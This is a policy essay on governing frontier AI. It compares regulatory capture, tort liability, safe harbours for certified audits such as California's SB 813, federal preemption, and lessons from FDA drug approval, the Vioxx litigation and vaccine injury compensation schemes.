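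Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, complain that scholars have often inferred capture merely because an industry benefited from a rule. Under their stricter test, anyone alleging capture should define the public interest in a way that critics could challenge, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry deliberately caused much of that shift. For example, when the Federal Radio Commission refused to expand the broadcast spectrum in 1927, listeners and manufacturers supported the decision along with broadcasters, and there is no evidence that broadcasters applied improper pressure. Many people have nevertheless treated the refusal as a favour to existing stations.

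Capture also varies in degree. Suppose a safety rule would prevent $100 million of harm a year and cost $40 million to follow. If lobbying weakens it so that it prevents only $70 million of harm at the same cost, society still gains $30 million, so repealing the rule would be a mistake. Moss and Carpenter call this weak capture. Strong capture, which they suspect is rare, is when regulation does more harm than good. They also think that industries now try to weaken rules more often than they use them to keep out competitors, in which case deregulation would often give the industry what it wanted.

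### Influence over AI policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* They spoke to current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, but not to anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Interviewees looked at a list of ways to influence policy and said which mattered most for AI.

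Agenda-setting, or influencing what policymakers discuss, came up in 15 interviews. One example was the argument that the United States must avoid regulation to win an AI race with China. Direct advocacy, including private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in 10, and control of information in 9. A former congressional staffer said companies prefer to fight over technical details, and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

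Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none, but only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. Most did not think industry had already captured American policy, although many worried about how much influence it had. The interviewees were outsiders, and the United States had almost no regulation of frontier AI to capture at the time, so their impressions are better evidence of how companies try to influence policy than of whether they succeed.

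Lobbying has grown since then. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counts more than 3,500 federal lobbyists who reported working on AI at least once in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists and 168 percent more than three years earlier. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* puts Washington lobbyists' income from AI work that year at almost $130 million. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026. These figures do not measure what the lobbying achieved.

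*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 news articles about the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits, and found 249 cases that fitted one of 27 patterns of corporate capture. Narratives such as "regulation stifles innovation" were among the most common. Under Moss and Carpenter's test, however, making that argument is capture only if it succeeds in moving policy away from the public interest.

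Evidence from formal consultations is more reassuring. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) analysed the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI consultations. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence overall than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources. The researchers found little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry control what regulators know.

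But companies may gain more influence by withholding information than by supplying it. In nine of Wei and colleagues' interviews, experts identified control of information as important, while only one expert discussed companies flooding officials with material. A count of citations would not show the influence a developer gained by withholding its most worrying test results. Requiring developers to hand over test results and incident reports would therefore reduce this kind of influence more than limiting what they can submit.

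### Whether courts are harder to influence

A company that wins over one federal agency may weaken the rules for the whole country. Van der Merwe and colleagues think tort law may be harder to influence through lobbying, because many judges and juries decide the cases. A developer could persuade the courts of forty states to take a narrow view of its duties and still lose a large verdict in California.

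Victims can also sue when officials choose not to act, and a captured agency that quietly drops an investigation normally cannot stop a private claim. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that technology companies had sometimes broken existing rules for ten years because enforcement agencies did not understand what was happening.

Companies can also limit their liability by persuading legislators to change the law that judges apply. Since the 1970s, doctors, insurers and manufacturers have lobbied for limits on lawsuits, a campaign known as tort reform. In 1975 California capped damages for pain and suffering in medical malpractice cases at $250,000, and it left the cap at that level for more than forty years. In 2005, after many cities had sued gun makers, Congress barred most claims against them over crimes committed with their guns, so they no longer had to defeat those claims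 court by court.

A company facing many similar claims can also influence precedent by settling the strong ones, so that courts rule mostly on weak ones. Even so, judge-made negligence law is probably harder for industry to capture than an agency. Weil's proposal is more exposed to industry influence than negligence law because it needs a legislature to enact strict liability and a government to set minimum insurance, and companies could lobby over both.

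Regulation has its own safeguards against industry influence. Moss and Carpenter list court review of agency decisions, public comment, press scrutiny and cost-benefit analysis. They also discuss proposals for independent experts and "devil's advocates" inside agencies. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society. Such expertise looks like the most useful remedy for AI, because an agency that can run its own tests depends less on what a developer chooses to tell it.

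Ball would avoid a central regulator, partly because of the politics of having one. He proposes that the government authorise several competing private bodies to oversee developers that volunteer. Competition would prevent any one body from controlling the field but would also let developers look for the most lenient overseer. Ball's safeguards against such a race to the bottom would depend on the government supervising the private bodies well.

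### Slow rules and slow courts

AI models change faster than rules or precedents. In May 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues gave GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 as examples of frontier systems. Two years later, METR was testing GPT-5.6 Sol. Ball says that developers also update existing models almost every week.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, but could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026. Legislators have postponed some of the act's other duties beyond that date. A narrower law can take effect sooner. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect the following January. Officials can act faster still if they already have broad powers, as when the White House used export controls to restrict Anthropic's models.

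Courts may not be faster than regulators. New York's highest court did not dismiss the claims over the 2022 Buffalo shooting until November 2026. Van der Merwe and colleagues concede that tort doctrine may develop too slowly for frontier AI, because a final judgment can take decades.

Even if courts are slow, a negligence judgment in 2030 could apply to a test that a developer ran in 2026, whereas a safety rule adopted in 2030 normally would not. Developers therefore have some reason to be careful before any court has ruled on a case like theirs. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that the threat of long litigation can itself influence how companies behave. But a developer that tries to be careful may still misjudge what a court will require.

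Weil replies that a statute can settle the liability rules before anyone has won damages. This avoids waiting for judges, but legislators are slow too. If Congress needed five years to agree on a licensing law, it might need just as long to agree on strict liability.

Once enacted, Weil's statute would be slow to go out of date, because it imposes a duty to pay for harm without naming specific precautions. A duty to write and follow a safety plan also stays current fairly well for the same reason. The insurance minimums in Weil's plan would still need regular revision, as the minimum bonds for oil and gas wells did.

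### The same audit for a large and a small firm

Some compliance costs hardly depend on a company's size. If an annual safety audit costs $2 million, a developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.01 percent of it on the audit, while one with $20 million would spend 10 percent, which could easily exceed its profit for the year. The larger firm might support the audit rule even if the rule did little for safety, because it would hurt the smaller competitor far more.

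*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that large technology companies often promote standards based on their own practices, knowing that rivals with fewer resources will struggle to meet them. The former congressional staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed described a similar motive. A company that already follows a practice spends little to comply when the law requires it, but its competitors have to catch up.

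The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, gives some evidence that regulation can favour large firms. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, followed more than 27,000 websites and the outside companies that supplied them with services such as advertising and analytics. In the week after the law took effect, websites' use of these suppliers for EU visitors fell by 15 percent. Websites were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17 percent, with Google and Facebook gaining relative to others. The overall rise in concentration had disappeared by the end of 2018, although it lasted in advertising.

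The data protection law applies to firms of nearly every size, but California's heaviest frontier duties apply only to firms with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For a firm at that threshold, the $2 million audit would cost 0.4 percent of revenue. An economist told Wei and colleagues that the barriers-to-entry argument "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". The audit would add 0.2 percent to the cost of a run that size. For companies at the frontier, computing power is a much greater barrier than the paperwork these laws require.

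Small developers exempted from the statute may also have too little money for liability to deter them. A legislature could base the threshold on what a model can do instead of the developer's revenue. But a fixed capability threshold would eventually cover small firms too, and Ball warns that some of them may be unable to comply.

Liability can favour large firms too. A small company may have to pay as much as a large one for lawyers and expert witnesses, and an insurer may need just as long to examine its models. The Texas bond rule mainly drove out small drillers. Without compulsory insurance, liability can favour small firms, but only because they are more likely to be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages they owe.

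### Whether regulation stopped nuclear power

Weil claims that regulation has "almost entirely stifled" American nuclear power since the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 strengthened that regulation, but his article offers no evidence for this. The act abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave its regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

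American utilities ordered dozens of reactors a year in the early 1970s but only a handful in 1975, the NRC's first year. The collapse was too sudden for the new agency to be the main cause. After the oil shock of 1973, demand for electricity grew much more slowly than utilities had expected, so they needed fewer plants of any kind. High interest rates also made it expensive to build a plant that would earn nothing for many years.

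Regulation probably explains more of what happened to reactors already under construction. Safety requirements changed during building, especially after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and builders had to redo work while interest on their loans mounted. The cost of the rules is therefore hard to separate from the cost of borrowing. A country could still regulate reactor safety and build quickly. France built most of its reactors in the late 1970s and 1980s, with a state-owned utility repeating a few standard designs.

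Strict liability with full insurance might have stopped nuclear power even earlier. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act to avoid that outcome. Weil says that nuclear power has proved much safer than coal or gas. If he is right, an insurance requirement like the one he wants for AI could have kept out nuclear power even though it was worth its risks.

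## What complying with regulation does to a lawsuit

A developer that has paid to meet safety rules will want its compliance to count in its favour when a victim sues. Legislators and courts decide how much it counts. A passed audit may be one piece of evidence among many, or it may end the case before it reaches a jury.

### One accident under five rules

Suppose a developer sells an AI agent that controls the cooling in warehouses. State law requires a safety audit every year, and the developer has passed every audit. The agent misreads a sensor, switches off the cooling and ruins $30 million of medicine. Two months earlier, an engineer had reported the fault to the developer's managers and estimated that a fix would cost $200,000, but they postponed the work. The auditors had not tested for this fault because the legal standard did not require them to.

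If the developer had broken a rule, the warehouse owner could have relied on negligence per se, the doctrine that breaking a safety statute can by itself establish negligence. If the law had required a test with faulty sensors and the developer had skipped it, the owner would mainly have had to prove causation and loss. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that the statute must be designed to protect victims against the sort of harm that occurred. California's SB 53 is aimed at catastrophes, so a developer that broke its published safety framework could argue that the act was not meant to prevent a $30 million loss.

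Breaking the rules hurts a company in court more than obeying them protects it. By default, American courts treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care, but a jury can decide that it was not enough. The engineer's report would probably outweigh the audits, because even a 1 percent chance of losing $30 million of medicine would have justified spending $200,000.

A legislature can go further and tell courts to presume that a developer that passed an audit took reasonable care. If the presumption gives way to contrary evidence, it adds little, because someone suing for negligence already has to prove carelessness. The warehouse owner would produce the engineer's report, and the case would continue much as before. The presumption matters more when the claimant has no such document. It doesn't help the developer under strict liability, where care is irrelevant.

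Conditional immunity defeats the claim if the developer has met a stated condition, such as passing the audit. The engineer's report would then matter only if it helped show that an exception applied. An exception for recklessness might apply, since managers knew of the fault and did not fix it. An exception only for intentional misconduct almost certainly would not, because nobody intended the medicine to spoil.

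Michigan once had a statute of this kind for drugs. It protected a manufacturer if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the drug and its label, unless the company had misled the agency or bribed an official. The legislature has since repealed it. Supporters of repeal objected that Michigan patients could not recover damages for injuries they could have sued over in other states.

The strongest protection is preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. If Congress had required the audits and barred states from demanding anything more, a judge could dismiss the warehouse owner's claim no matter how careless the managers had been.

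### When federal approval displaces state claims

Two Supreme Court cases about FDA approval, decided a year apart, had opposite results. *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that ruptured in Charles Riegel's coronary artery during surgery. The FDA had reviewed the catheter's safety and effectiveness in detail before approving it. Riegel and his wife sued under New York law and lost.

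According to the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*, the court held by eight votes to one that a 1976 statute barred claims such as strict liability and negligent design. The statute overrides state requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. That wording still allows a claim that a manufacturer broke the federal requirements, since such a claim adds nothing to them.

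In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the FDA's approvals of a drug and its label were not a complete defence to a lawsuit over inadequate warnings. Diana Levine, a professional musician, lost her livelihood after she was injured by an injection of Phenergan, an anti-nausea drug. The FDA had approved the drug in 1955 and later approved changes to its label, but a Vermont jury found that an adequate warning about the method of injection would have prevented the injury.

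Wyeth argued that adding a stronger warning would have broken federal labelling rules. But an FDA regulation let manufacturers strengthen a warning without prior approval, as Quimbee's *Wyeth v. Levine* explains. The court held that the manufacturer is responsible for its label at all times, according to the Federalist Society's summary. Wyeth also argued that Congress had entrusted labelling decisions to the FDA, but the court found that Congress had not meant the drug statute to displace state claims over inadequate warnings.

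The device statute, by contrast, contained a clause displacing state requirements. The manufacturers also differed in how freely they could act on new information. Once the FDA has approved a device, its maker cannot change it in ways that affect safety without the agency's permission (Quimbee's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*). Makers of generic drugs have less freedom over warnings than Wyeth had, because federal law generally requires their labels to match the branded drug's. They can argue that a state claim over the label would punish them for failing to make a change that federal law forbids.

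A frontier developer that can correct its model at any time is closer to Wyeth's position. If a licensing law required officials to clear every change to an approved model before it was made, the developer would have a better argument for protection from liability. But that requirement could also delay urgent fixes.

Concurring in *Wyeth v. Levine*, Breyer (2009) wrote that state tort law will sometimes help the FDA "uncover unknown drug hazards". He also noted that the court had not considered a specific FDA regulation with the force of law, which might preempt state claims. If Congress gave an AI regulator similar authority, companies that had failed to get immunity from Congress could still lobby the agency for such a regulation.

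### Private certifiers in exchange for immunity

Ball would use conditional immunity to encourage developers to accept voluntary oversight. A government-licensed private body would audit each participating developer yearly against its published standards. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the developer's models could not sue the developer in tort. The developer would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the private body withdrew the protection because the developer had broken the standards.

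The protection would not cover harm from a developer's own use of its models, so it would not have stopped Hugging Face from suing OpenAI. It would not defeat the warehouse owner's claim either, because nobody misused the agent.

Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone, and he thinks legislation handles the misuse of such widely used technologies better than lawsuits do. People cheated over the phone, for example, cannot sue the phone company. Courts ask whether a harm was foreseeable, but almost any human act draws on intelligence, so he doubts that a developer could tell where its responsibility ends. He also expects claimants to sue whichever company has the most money. His example is Manus, an agent that a Chinese start-up built with models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If it harmed someone, Anthropic would be the easiest target, whatever its share of the blame.

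The telephone comparison is only partly convincing. An AI developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests, which gives it much more control over misuse than an electricity company has. Victims of misuse may also have nobody else worth suing, because the criminal has no money or is never identified. Ball's exceptions would leave ordinary negligence protected, so a certified developer that carelessly released a model with weak safeguards would owe these victims nothing.

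Developers would also choose their certifier. To stop them from choosing the most lenient one, Ball would let the government revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would end the protection of every developer it had certified. He admits that this is a crude remedy. If one certifier covered three of the five leading developers and had been lax with one of them, officials might hesitate to revoke its licence because doing so would also expose the other two to lawsuits.

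In the 2026 article *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil prefers insurers to paid auditors. An insurer that underestimates a risk has to pay the resulting claims, at least until it goes bankrupt, while a certifier risks only its licence and reputation. Ball's plan would weaken the insurance Weil wants, since insurers have no reason to charge for claims that nobody can bring.

Ball suggests some weaker versions. Full protection might apply only to incidents that cause less than, say, $500 million in property damage, with either a presumption of care or no protection above that amount. Alternatively, certified developers could receive that presumption against all tort claims, though he expects that some companies would then decline to join.

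The RISE Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would protect AI developers from civil liability if they published documentation of how their models work and where they fail. It covers tools that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use in serving clients. A developer would lose the protection if it acted recklessly. Disclosure helps a doctor decide when to distrust a tool, but it does not fix the tool's faults. A patient hurt by the tool might have a claim only against the doctor.

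### How SB 813 lost its shield

California considered a broader immunity than Ball's but ended up with none. Senator Jerry McNerney introduced the bill, SB 813. Its sponsor was Fathom, where Ball was a fellow and which hoped to become a certifier, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The table shows how the bill changed.

| Version | Who would approve the private assessors | Effect in court |
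|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney general | Certification defeats claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Attorney general | Courts presume that the developer of a certified model took reasonable care |
| January 2026 | A new state commission | No protection among the main provisions |
| June 2026 | A state agency, using a new commission's criteria | Missing a standard does not by itself create liability |
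| Signed September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

The first version protected both the developer of a certified system and the companies that used it. The Judiciary Committee's analysis gives the example of a company that puts certified self-driving software in its cars despite noticing serious safety problems. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer. The analysis warns that companies would avoid examining certified systems so that nobody could show they had intended any harm. It also predicts that certifiers competing for business would lower their standards.

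Consumer lawyers opposed the bill, and so did the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group. The industry groups objected that the bill left terms such as "heightened care" undefined and excluded industry from the certifying bodies. Immunity was evidently not enough to make them support a bill whose certifiers they could not influence.

McNerney agreed to replace the immunity with a presumption that a claimant could overcome with admissible evidence. In *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the Senate Committee on Appropriations thought even the presumption might encourage lawsuits and make them more complex. By January 2026, the protection no longer appeared in the provisions summarised in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), and TechNet was objecting that the bill lacked clear incentives. The June version described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and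 Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) had two levels of standard, one for complying with the law and one for substantially exceeding it. The final act drops both levels and the commission.

Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". Developers do not have to hire one, but those that do can pay it at market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.

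In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit performed to a standard identified under the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This largely restates the default rule, although it may help a developer get the audit before a jury. The clause applies whether or not the audit's result was favourable, so a claimant could presumably use an unfavourable audit as evidence.

Developers might still volunteer for certification because it could reassure customers and government buyers, a benefit the Judiciary Committee recognised in its analysis. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the framework as voluntary and flexible.

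The weight a jury should give an audit depends on what the auditor examined. The audits in Illinois's SB 315 cover a developer's internal controls and its compliance with the act. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would require licensed organisations to assess twice a year whether a large developer's safety framework is adequate. A finding that the framework is adequate would be better evidence of reasonable care than a finding that the developer followed it.

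### What a federal ban would do to state claims

A federal ban on state rules for AI development could block damages claims even if it didn't mention lawsuits. Under *Riegel*, a ban on state "requirements" can cover negligence and strict liability claims as well as statutes. If Congress barred states from imposing requirements on how companies develop AI models, the ban would plainly threaten SB 53. OpenAI could also argue that a verdict over how it isolated its July tests would impose a state requirement on development.

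The answer would depend mainly on the savings clause, the part of a federal statute that lists the state laws it leaves in force. If the clause expressly preserved common-law damages claims, the ban itself would not stop Hugging Face from suing. If it preserved only "generally applicable" laws, an ordinary negligence claim would probably survive, because the duty to take reasonable care applies to everyone. A strict liability statute written for frontier developers, like the one Weil proposes, would probably not survive. California's law that stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy would also be in doubt, since it applies only to those who developed, modified or used AI (GovBuddy's *AB 316*).

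Even a clear savings clause might not settle every case. Wyeth was able to argue that its federal and state duties conflicted even though Congress had not expressly displaced claims over drug warnings. A developer could make a similar argument if a federal rule required one method of containing agents and a claimant said the developer should have used another, incompatible method.

Medtronic's immunity followed a detailed federal review of its catheter. Frontier developers face no comparable mandatory review. A ban that blocked damages claims without creating such a review would therefore remove liability and put no regulation in its place.

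### What a safe harbour buys

Suppose an accident would cost $1 billion and a developer's current practices leave a 3 percent chance of it each year. Certification requires precautions costing $8 million a year, which cut the chance to 2 percent. Another precaution, which is not in the standard, would cost $4 million and cut the chance to 1 percent.

Under ordinary liability, a large developer that could pay the full $1 billion has reason to take all these precautions, since each prevents $10 million of expected harm. If certification brings full immunity, the developer will spend the $8 million to qualify and skip the last precaution, leaving society $6 million a year worse off. A start-up with only $100 million to lose expects to pay $3 million in damages, so it would not spend $8 million to avoid them, and the safe harbour would not make it more careful.

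The example assumes that courts judge care accurately and that developers can predict their decisions. Ball's best argument against this is that the first standards would come from judges and juries without expertise, ruling on whichever cases happened to reach them. A developer that expected juries to blame it whatever it did might keep a valuable product off the market. Immunity could then be worth the loss of some precautions, especially if certifiers revised their standards often. Van der Merwe and colleagues accept that conditional shields might balance innovation and safety, but worry that safety practice would stop improving once companies had no reason to exceed the standard.

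A legislature that can make the audit compulsory does not need to offer immunity to get developers to participate. In the example, a compulsory standard with ordinary liability would lead the large developer to take every precaution and require the start-up to take the first set. Several groups opposing SB 813, including the Children's Advocacy Institute, argued that California should simply regulate AI like other potentially dangerous products.

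If legislators have to offer protection, they could withdraw it whenever a developer knew of a danger that the standard missed. The warehouse owner would then win with the engineer's report. But the exception would give developers a reason not to look for such dangers, so the standard would also have to require them to look.

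## Drug approval, product liability and vaccine compensation

In the United States, a company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell a prescription drug, and patients can usually still sue the company if the drug injures them. Vaccines also need approval, but a public fund pays for most injuries and manufacturers face little liability.

### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

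A company first tests a new drug in the laboratory and on animals. It then sends the FDA a plan for testing the drug on people, which the agency can block. In phase 1, researchers look for a safe dose, usually by giving the drug to a few dozen healthy volunteers. In phase 2, they give it to perhaps a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. In phase 3, they randomly assign hundreds or thousands of patients to receive either the drug or a comparison treatment, such as a placebo. Because the assignment is random, a large difference between the groups is probably due to the drug.

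A company seeking approval for a drug has to prove that the drug works for a particular use and that its benefits outweigh its risks. If the evidence is inconclusive, the drug stays off the market. In a negligence case, the injured person has the burden of proof and loses if the evidence is inconclusive. When nobody understands a technology's risks well, who has the burden of proof may matter more than the safety standard.

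The FDA also approves the label, which states the drug's uses, doses and known dangers. Doctors may prescribe the drug for other purposes, but the company generally may not promote it for them.

Trials miss rare side effects. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has about a 74 percent chance of producing no cases at all. Once a million people take the drug, it will seriously harm about 100 of them. Manufacturers therefore have to report side effects they learn of after the drug goes on sale, and the FDA can demand further studies, order a stronger warning or withdraw its approval.

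Testing can also cause deaths by delaying a good drug. Suppose a drug would save 4,000 people a year, and the FDA is considering an extra six-month trial. If the drug is sound, 2,000 people die because of the delay. If it has a hidden fault, the trial prevents 10,000 deaths. The trial is worth running only if the chance of a fault is above about one in six. Officials have a reason to demand it even at lower odds, because the public blames them for a dangerous drug but seldom hears of the patients who died waiting for a safe one. Those patients' families cannot sue anyone, so liability does not correct an overcautious regulator. But caution can also prevent harm. Thalidomide caused thousands of birth defects abroad around 1960, while an FDA reviewer who wanted more evidence kept it off the American market.

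### Vioxx

Merck began selling Vioxx, a painkiller for arthritis, in 1999. The next year a large trial found more heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx than among those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck said this was because naproxen protected the heart. The FDA had these results, but the trial had no placebo group to show whether Vioxx raised the risk or naproxen lowered it. The agency also had to negotiate changes to the label with Merck, which did not add the heart findings until 2002. In 2004 a placebo-controlled trial showed that Vioxx itself raised the risk, and Merck withdrew the drug.

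Tens of thousands of patients sued Merck. Their lawyers obtained internal emails and drafts through discovery, and researchers later used these to argue that Merck had played down unfavourable results and prepared articles for academics to sign. Merck won some of the trials, lost others and paid billions of dollars to settle most of the claims.

Merck took Vioxx off the market because of a clinical trial, and most of the lawsuits came afterwards. The litigation added compensation and a detailed account of the company's conduct. It may also have made other drug companies more careful with early warning signs, though that is hard to measure. The FDA's main weakness in the case was that it could not simply order a new warning on the label, a power Congress gave it in 2007.

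### Compensation without a negligent manufacturer

In the early 1980s, parents sued the makers of the DTP vaccine, which protects against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, claiming it had caused brain damage. Some manufacturers stopped making it. Congress feared that lawsuits would cause shortages, so it created a no-fault compensation scheme in 1986, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026).

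An injured person files a petition against the Secretary of Health and Human Services, not the manufacturer. A special master, who works much like a judge, decides the petition. The petitioner doesn't have to show that the manufacturer did anything wrong, but must connect the injury to the vaccine in one of two ways.

The easier way to prove causation is to match the Vaccine Injury Table, a federal regulation that lists injuries for each vaccine and how soon each must appear. A certain kind of shoulder injury, for example, must begin within 48 hours of the injection. If the case matches, the law presumes the vaccine caused the injury unless the government proves otherwise. A petitioner whose injury is not on the table must offer a medical theory of how the vaccine could cause it, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and evidence that the timing fits.

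Successful petitioners can recover medical costs, lost earnings and damages for pain and suffering, but not punitive damages. The estate of someone who died receives $250,000. PolicyRisk (2026) reports that damages for pain and suffering are capped at the same amount. Prices have roughly tripled since Congress set these sums in 1986, so they are now worth about a third as much.

A $0.75 tax on each dose finances the fund that pays the awards. The fund also pays the petitioner's lawyer, even in a losing case if the petition was reasonable and made in good faith. The lawyer may not take a share of the award.

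A victim seeking more than $1,000 must go through the scheme before suing a manufacturer. She can reject the outcome and sue, or leave the scheme if the special master has not decided within 240 days. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the statute generally bars damages for unavoidable side effects. The remaining claims are mainly about badly made batches and inadequate warnings, so lawsuits give a company little reason to look for a safer design.

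### How well the fund pays

The scheme had paid about $5.6 billion by August 2026, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026), a monthly report from the Health Resources and Services Administration, which helps run it. About half of the 26,670 decided petitions had succeeded. A third of the dismissals came in 2011 and 2012, after special masters had rejected test cases alleging that vaccines cause autism. Petitioners now succeed much more often. Pearlman's *Report from the Department of Justice* (2025) records that about 85 percent of the 1,713 petitions decided between June 2024 and November 2025 won compensation. Nearly half of these awards came through settlements, in which the government does not concede that the vaccine caused the injury.

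A petition still takes two to three years on average. The law allows only eight special masters, and they had more than 3,400 pending petitions in September 2025. Annual filings had grown by 62 percent in ten years.

Over the scheme's lifetime, petitioners' legal fees and costs have taken about 11 percent of the fund's payments, while in asbestos litigation claimants' lawyers and related expenses took about 39 percent of what defendants paid to the claimants' side. But the scheme's legal costs rose from 5 percent of payments in 1997 to 31 percent in 2025. Over the same period, the average award fell from about $640,000 to $138,000 and legal fees per successful case doubled. Legal costs evidently take a much larger share of a no-fault system's payments when it handles many small claims that still need lawyers and medical evidence.

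### Whether vaccines became less safe

Removing most of the vaccine manufacturers' liability made it possible to test whether that liability had added anything to FDA approval. *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA* (Philipson, Sun and Goldman, 2009) found that vaccine prices fell after the compensation scheme began in 1988 and that safety did not change.

The study's theory follows from Shavell's point that a firm facing both instruments takes whichever level of care is higher. Philipson and Sun, in *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?*, argue that using both can be inefficient when the regulator already requires and properly enforces more safety than liability would produce. Suppose a vaccine that meets the FDA's standard has a 1 in 100,000 chance per dose of causing a $1 million injury. Full liability adds $10 to the expected cost of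 each dose. If the best remaining precaution costs $8 per dose and halves the risk, taking it saves the company only $5 in expected liability, so the company raises the price instead. Some people then go without a vaccine that would have protected them and those around them. If the precaution cost $3, however, liability would make the company take it even though approval doesn't require it.

The vaccine result is good evidence that liability can raise prices without an obvious gain in safety. It is weaker evidence that liability had no effect on safety, because serious injuries are so rare that even a large change in risk would be hard to detect. HRSA puts the rate at about one compensated person per million doses, although its own counts for 2006 to 2024 give nearly two.

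The result also depends on the regulator enforcing its standard well. Van der Merwe and colleagues think the threat of damages is especially valuable where officials find it hard to detect violations. The FDA can check a company's trial data before approving a drug, but the Vioxx case suggests that it has less control once the drug is on sale. Frontier AI has no approval standard that demands more care than liability would, so the study gives little support for exempting developers now.

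### The emergency programme

Injuries from COVID-19 vaccines fall under a separate scheme, the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program, which covers vaccines, drugs and other products that the government recommends in a public health emergency. Winning compensation from this program is much harder.

| | Vaccine scheme | Emergency programme |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Special masters attached to a federal court | HRSA |
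| Time limit | Three years from first symptoms, or two from a death | One year |
| What it pays for | Medical care, lost earnings, pain and suffering, death, legal fees | Unreimbursed medical care, lost income, death |
| Decided claims that qualified | 50 percent | 2 percent |

By June 2026 the emergency programme had received 14,760 claims and compensated 90, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). Another 6,756 were still pending. Claimants must produce "compelling, reliable, valid, medical and scientific evidence" unless an official injury table covers their case. But most rejected claims failed before anyone assessed the scientific evidence. A third missed the deadline, and 39 percent lacked the required medical records. Only 21 percent failed because the evidence was too weak or the injury did not qualify.

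Payments can also be very small. HRSA (2025) lists an award of $30.93 to a person with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The programme does not cover costs that insurance has already paid, which probably explains some of the smallest payments.

The programme has sped up. *COVID-19*, a report by the federal spending watchdog GAO, found that officials had decided only 3,483 claims by June 2024. They decided about 4,500 more in the next two years. CIDRAP's *HHS seeks to add COVID-19 countermeasure injuries to federal compensation program* reports that the health department planned to propose an injury table for COVID-19 products in November 2026 and take comments until January 2027. A table would spare some claimants from having to prove causation, but it would not help those who had missed the deadline.

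### Who controls the table

The health secretary can add injuries to the main vaccine table or remove them, subject to challenge in court. Officials added the shoulder injury in 2017. A January 2021 rule removed it, but the department later rescinded that rule.

The current secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., founded an anti-vaccine group before taking office and said in July 2025 that the compensation scheme was broken. He has since removed at least four of the nine members of the commission that advises on it, according to *RFK Jr. Revamps Commission That Advises on Vaccine Injury Program* in tdefender, an advocacy newsletter, which cites the news site STAT. In October 2026 he launched a wider effort to document health problems after vaccination. At the time, the table listed 14 injuries across 16 types of vaccine, according to *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*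 in The Jerusalem Post.

Some news reports have speculated that Kennedy might add autism to the table, although extensive research has found no link. The fund could not cover many such claims. Manufacturers distributed an average of about 300 million doses a year between 2006 and 2024, which at $0.75 each brings in roughly $223 million a year, slightly more than the fund paid out in 2025. If 10,000 more families a year won an average award, the fund's annual costs would rise by about $1.4 billion. The presumption makes the scheme quick, but it also gives whoever writes the table a great deal of power over the scheme.

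### Which parts would fit AI

General-purpose models clearly meet only one of the conditions that make these arrangements work, which is that somebody could pay into a fund. They partly meet two more, a fixed product and measurable outcomes. They have no defined use, and few of the injuries they cause would be easy to recognise.

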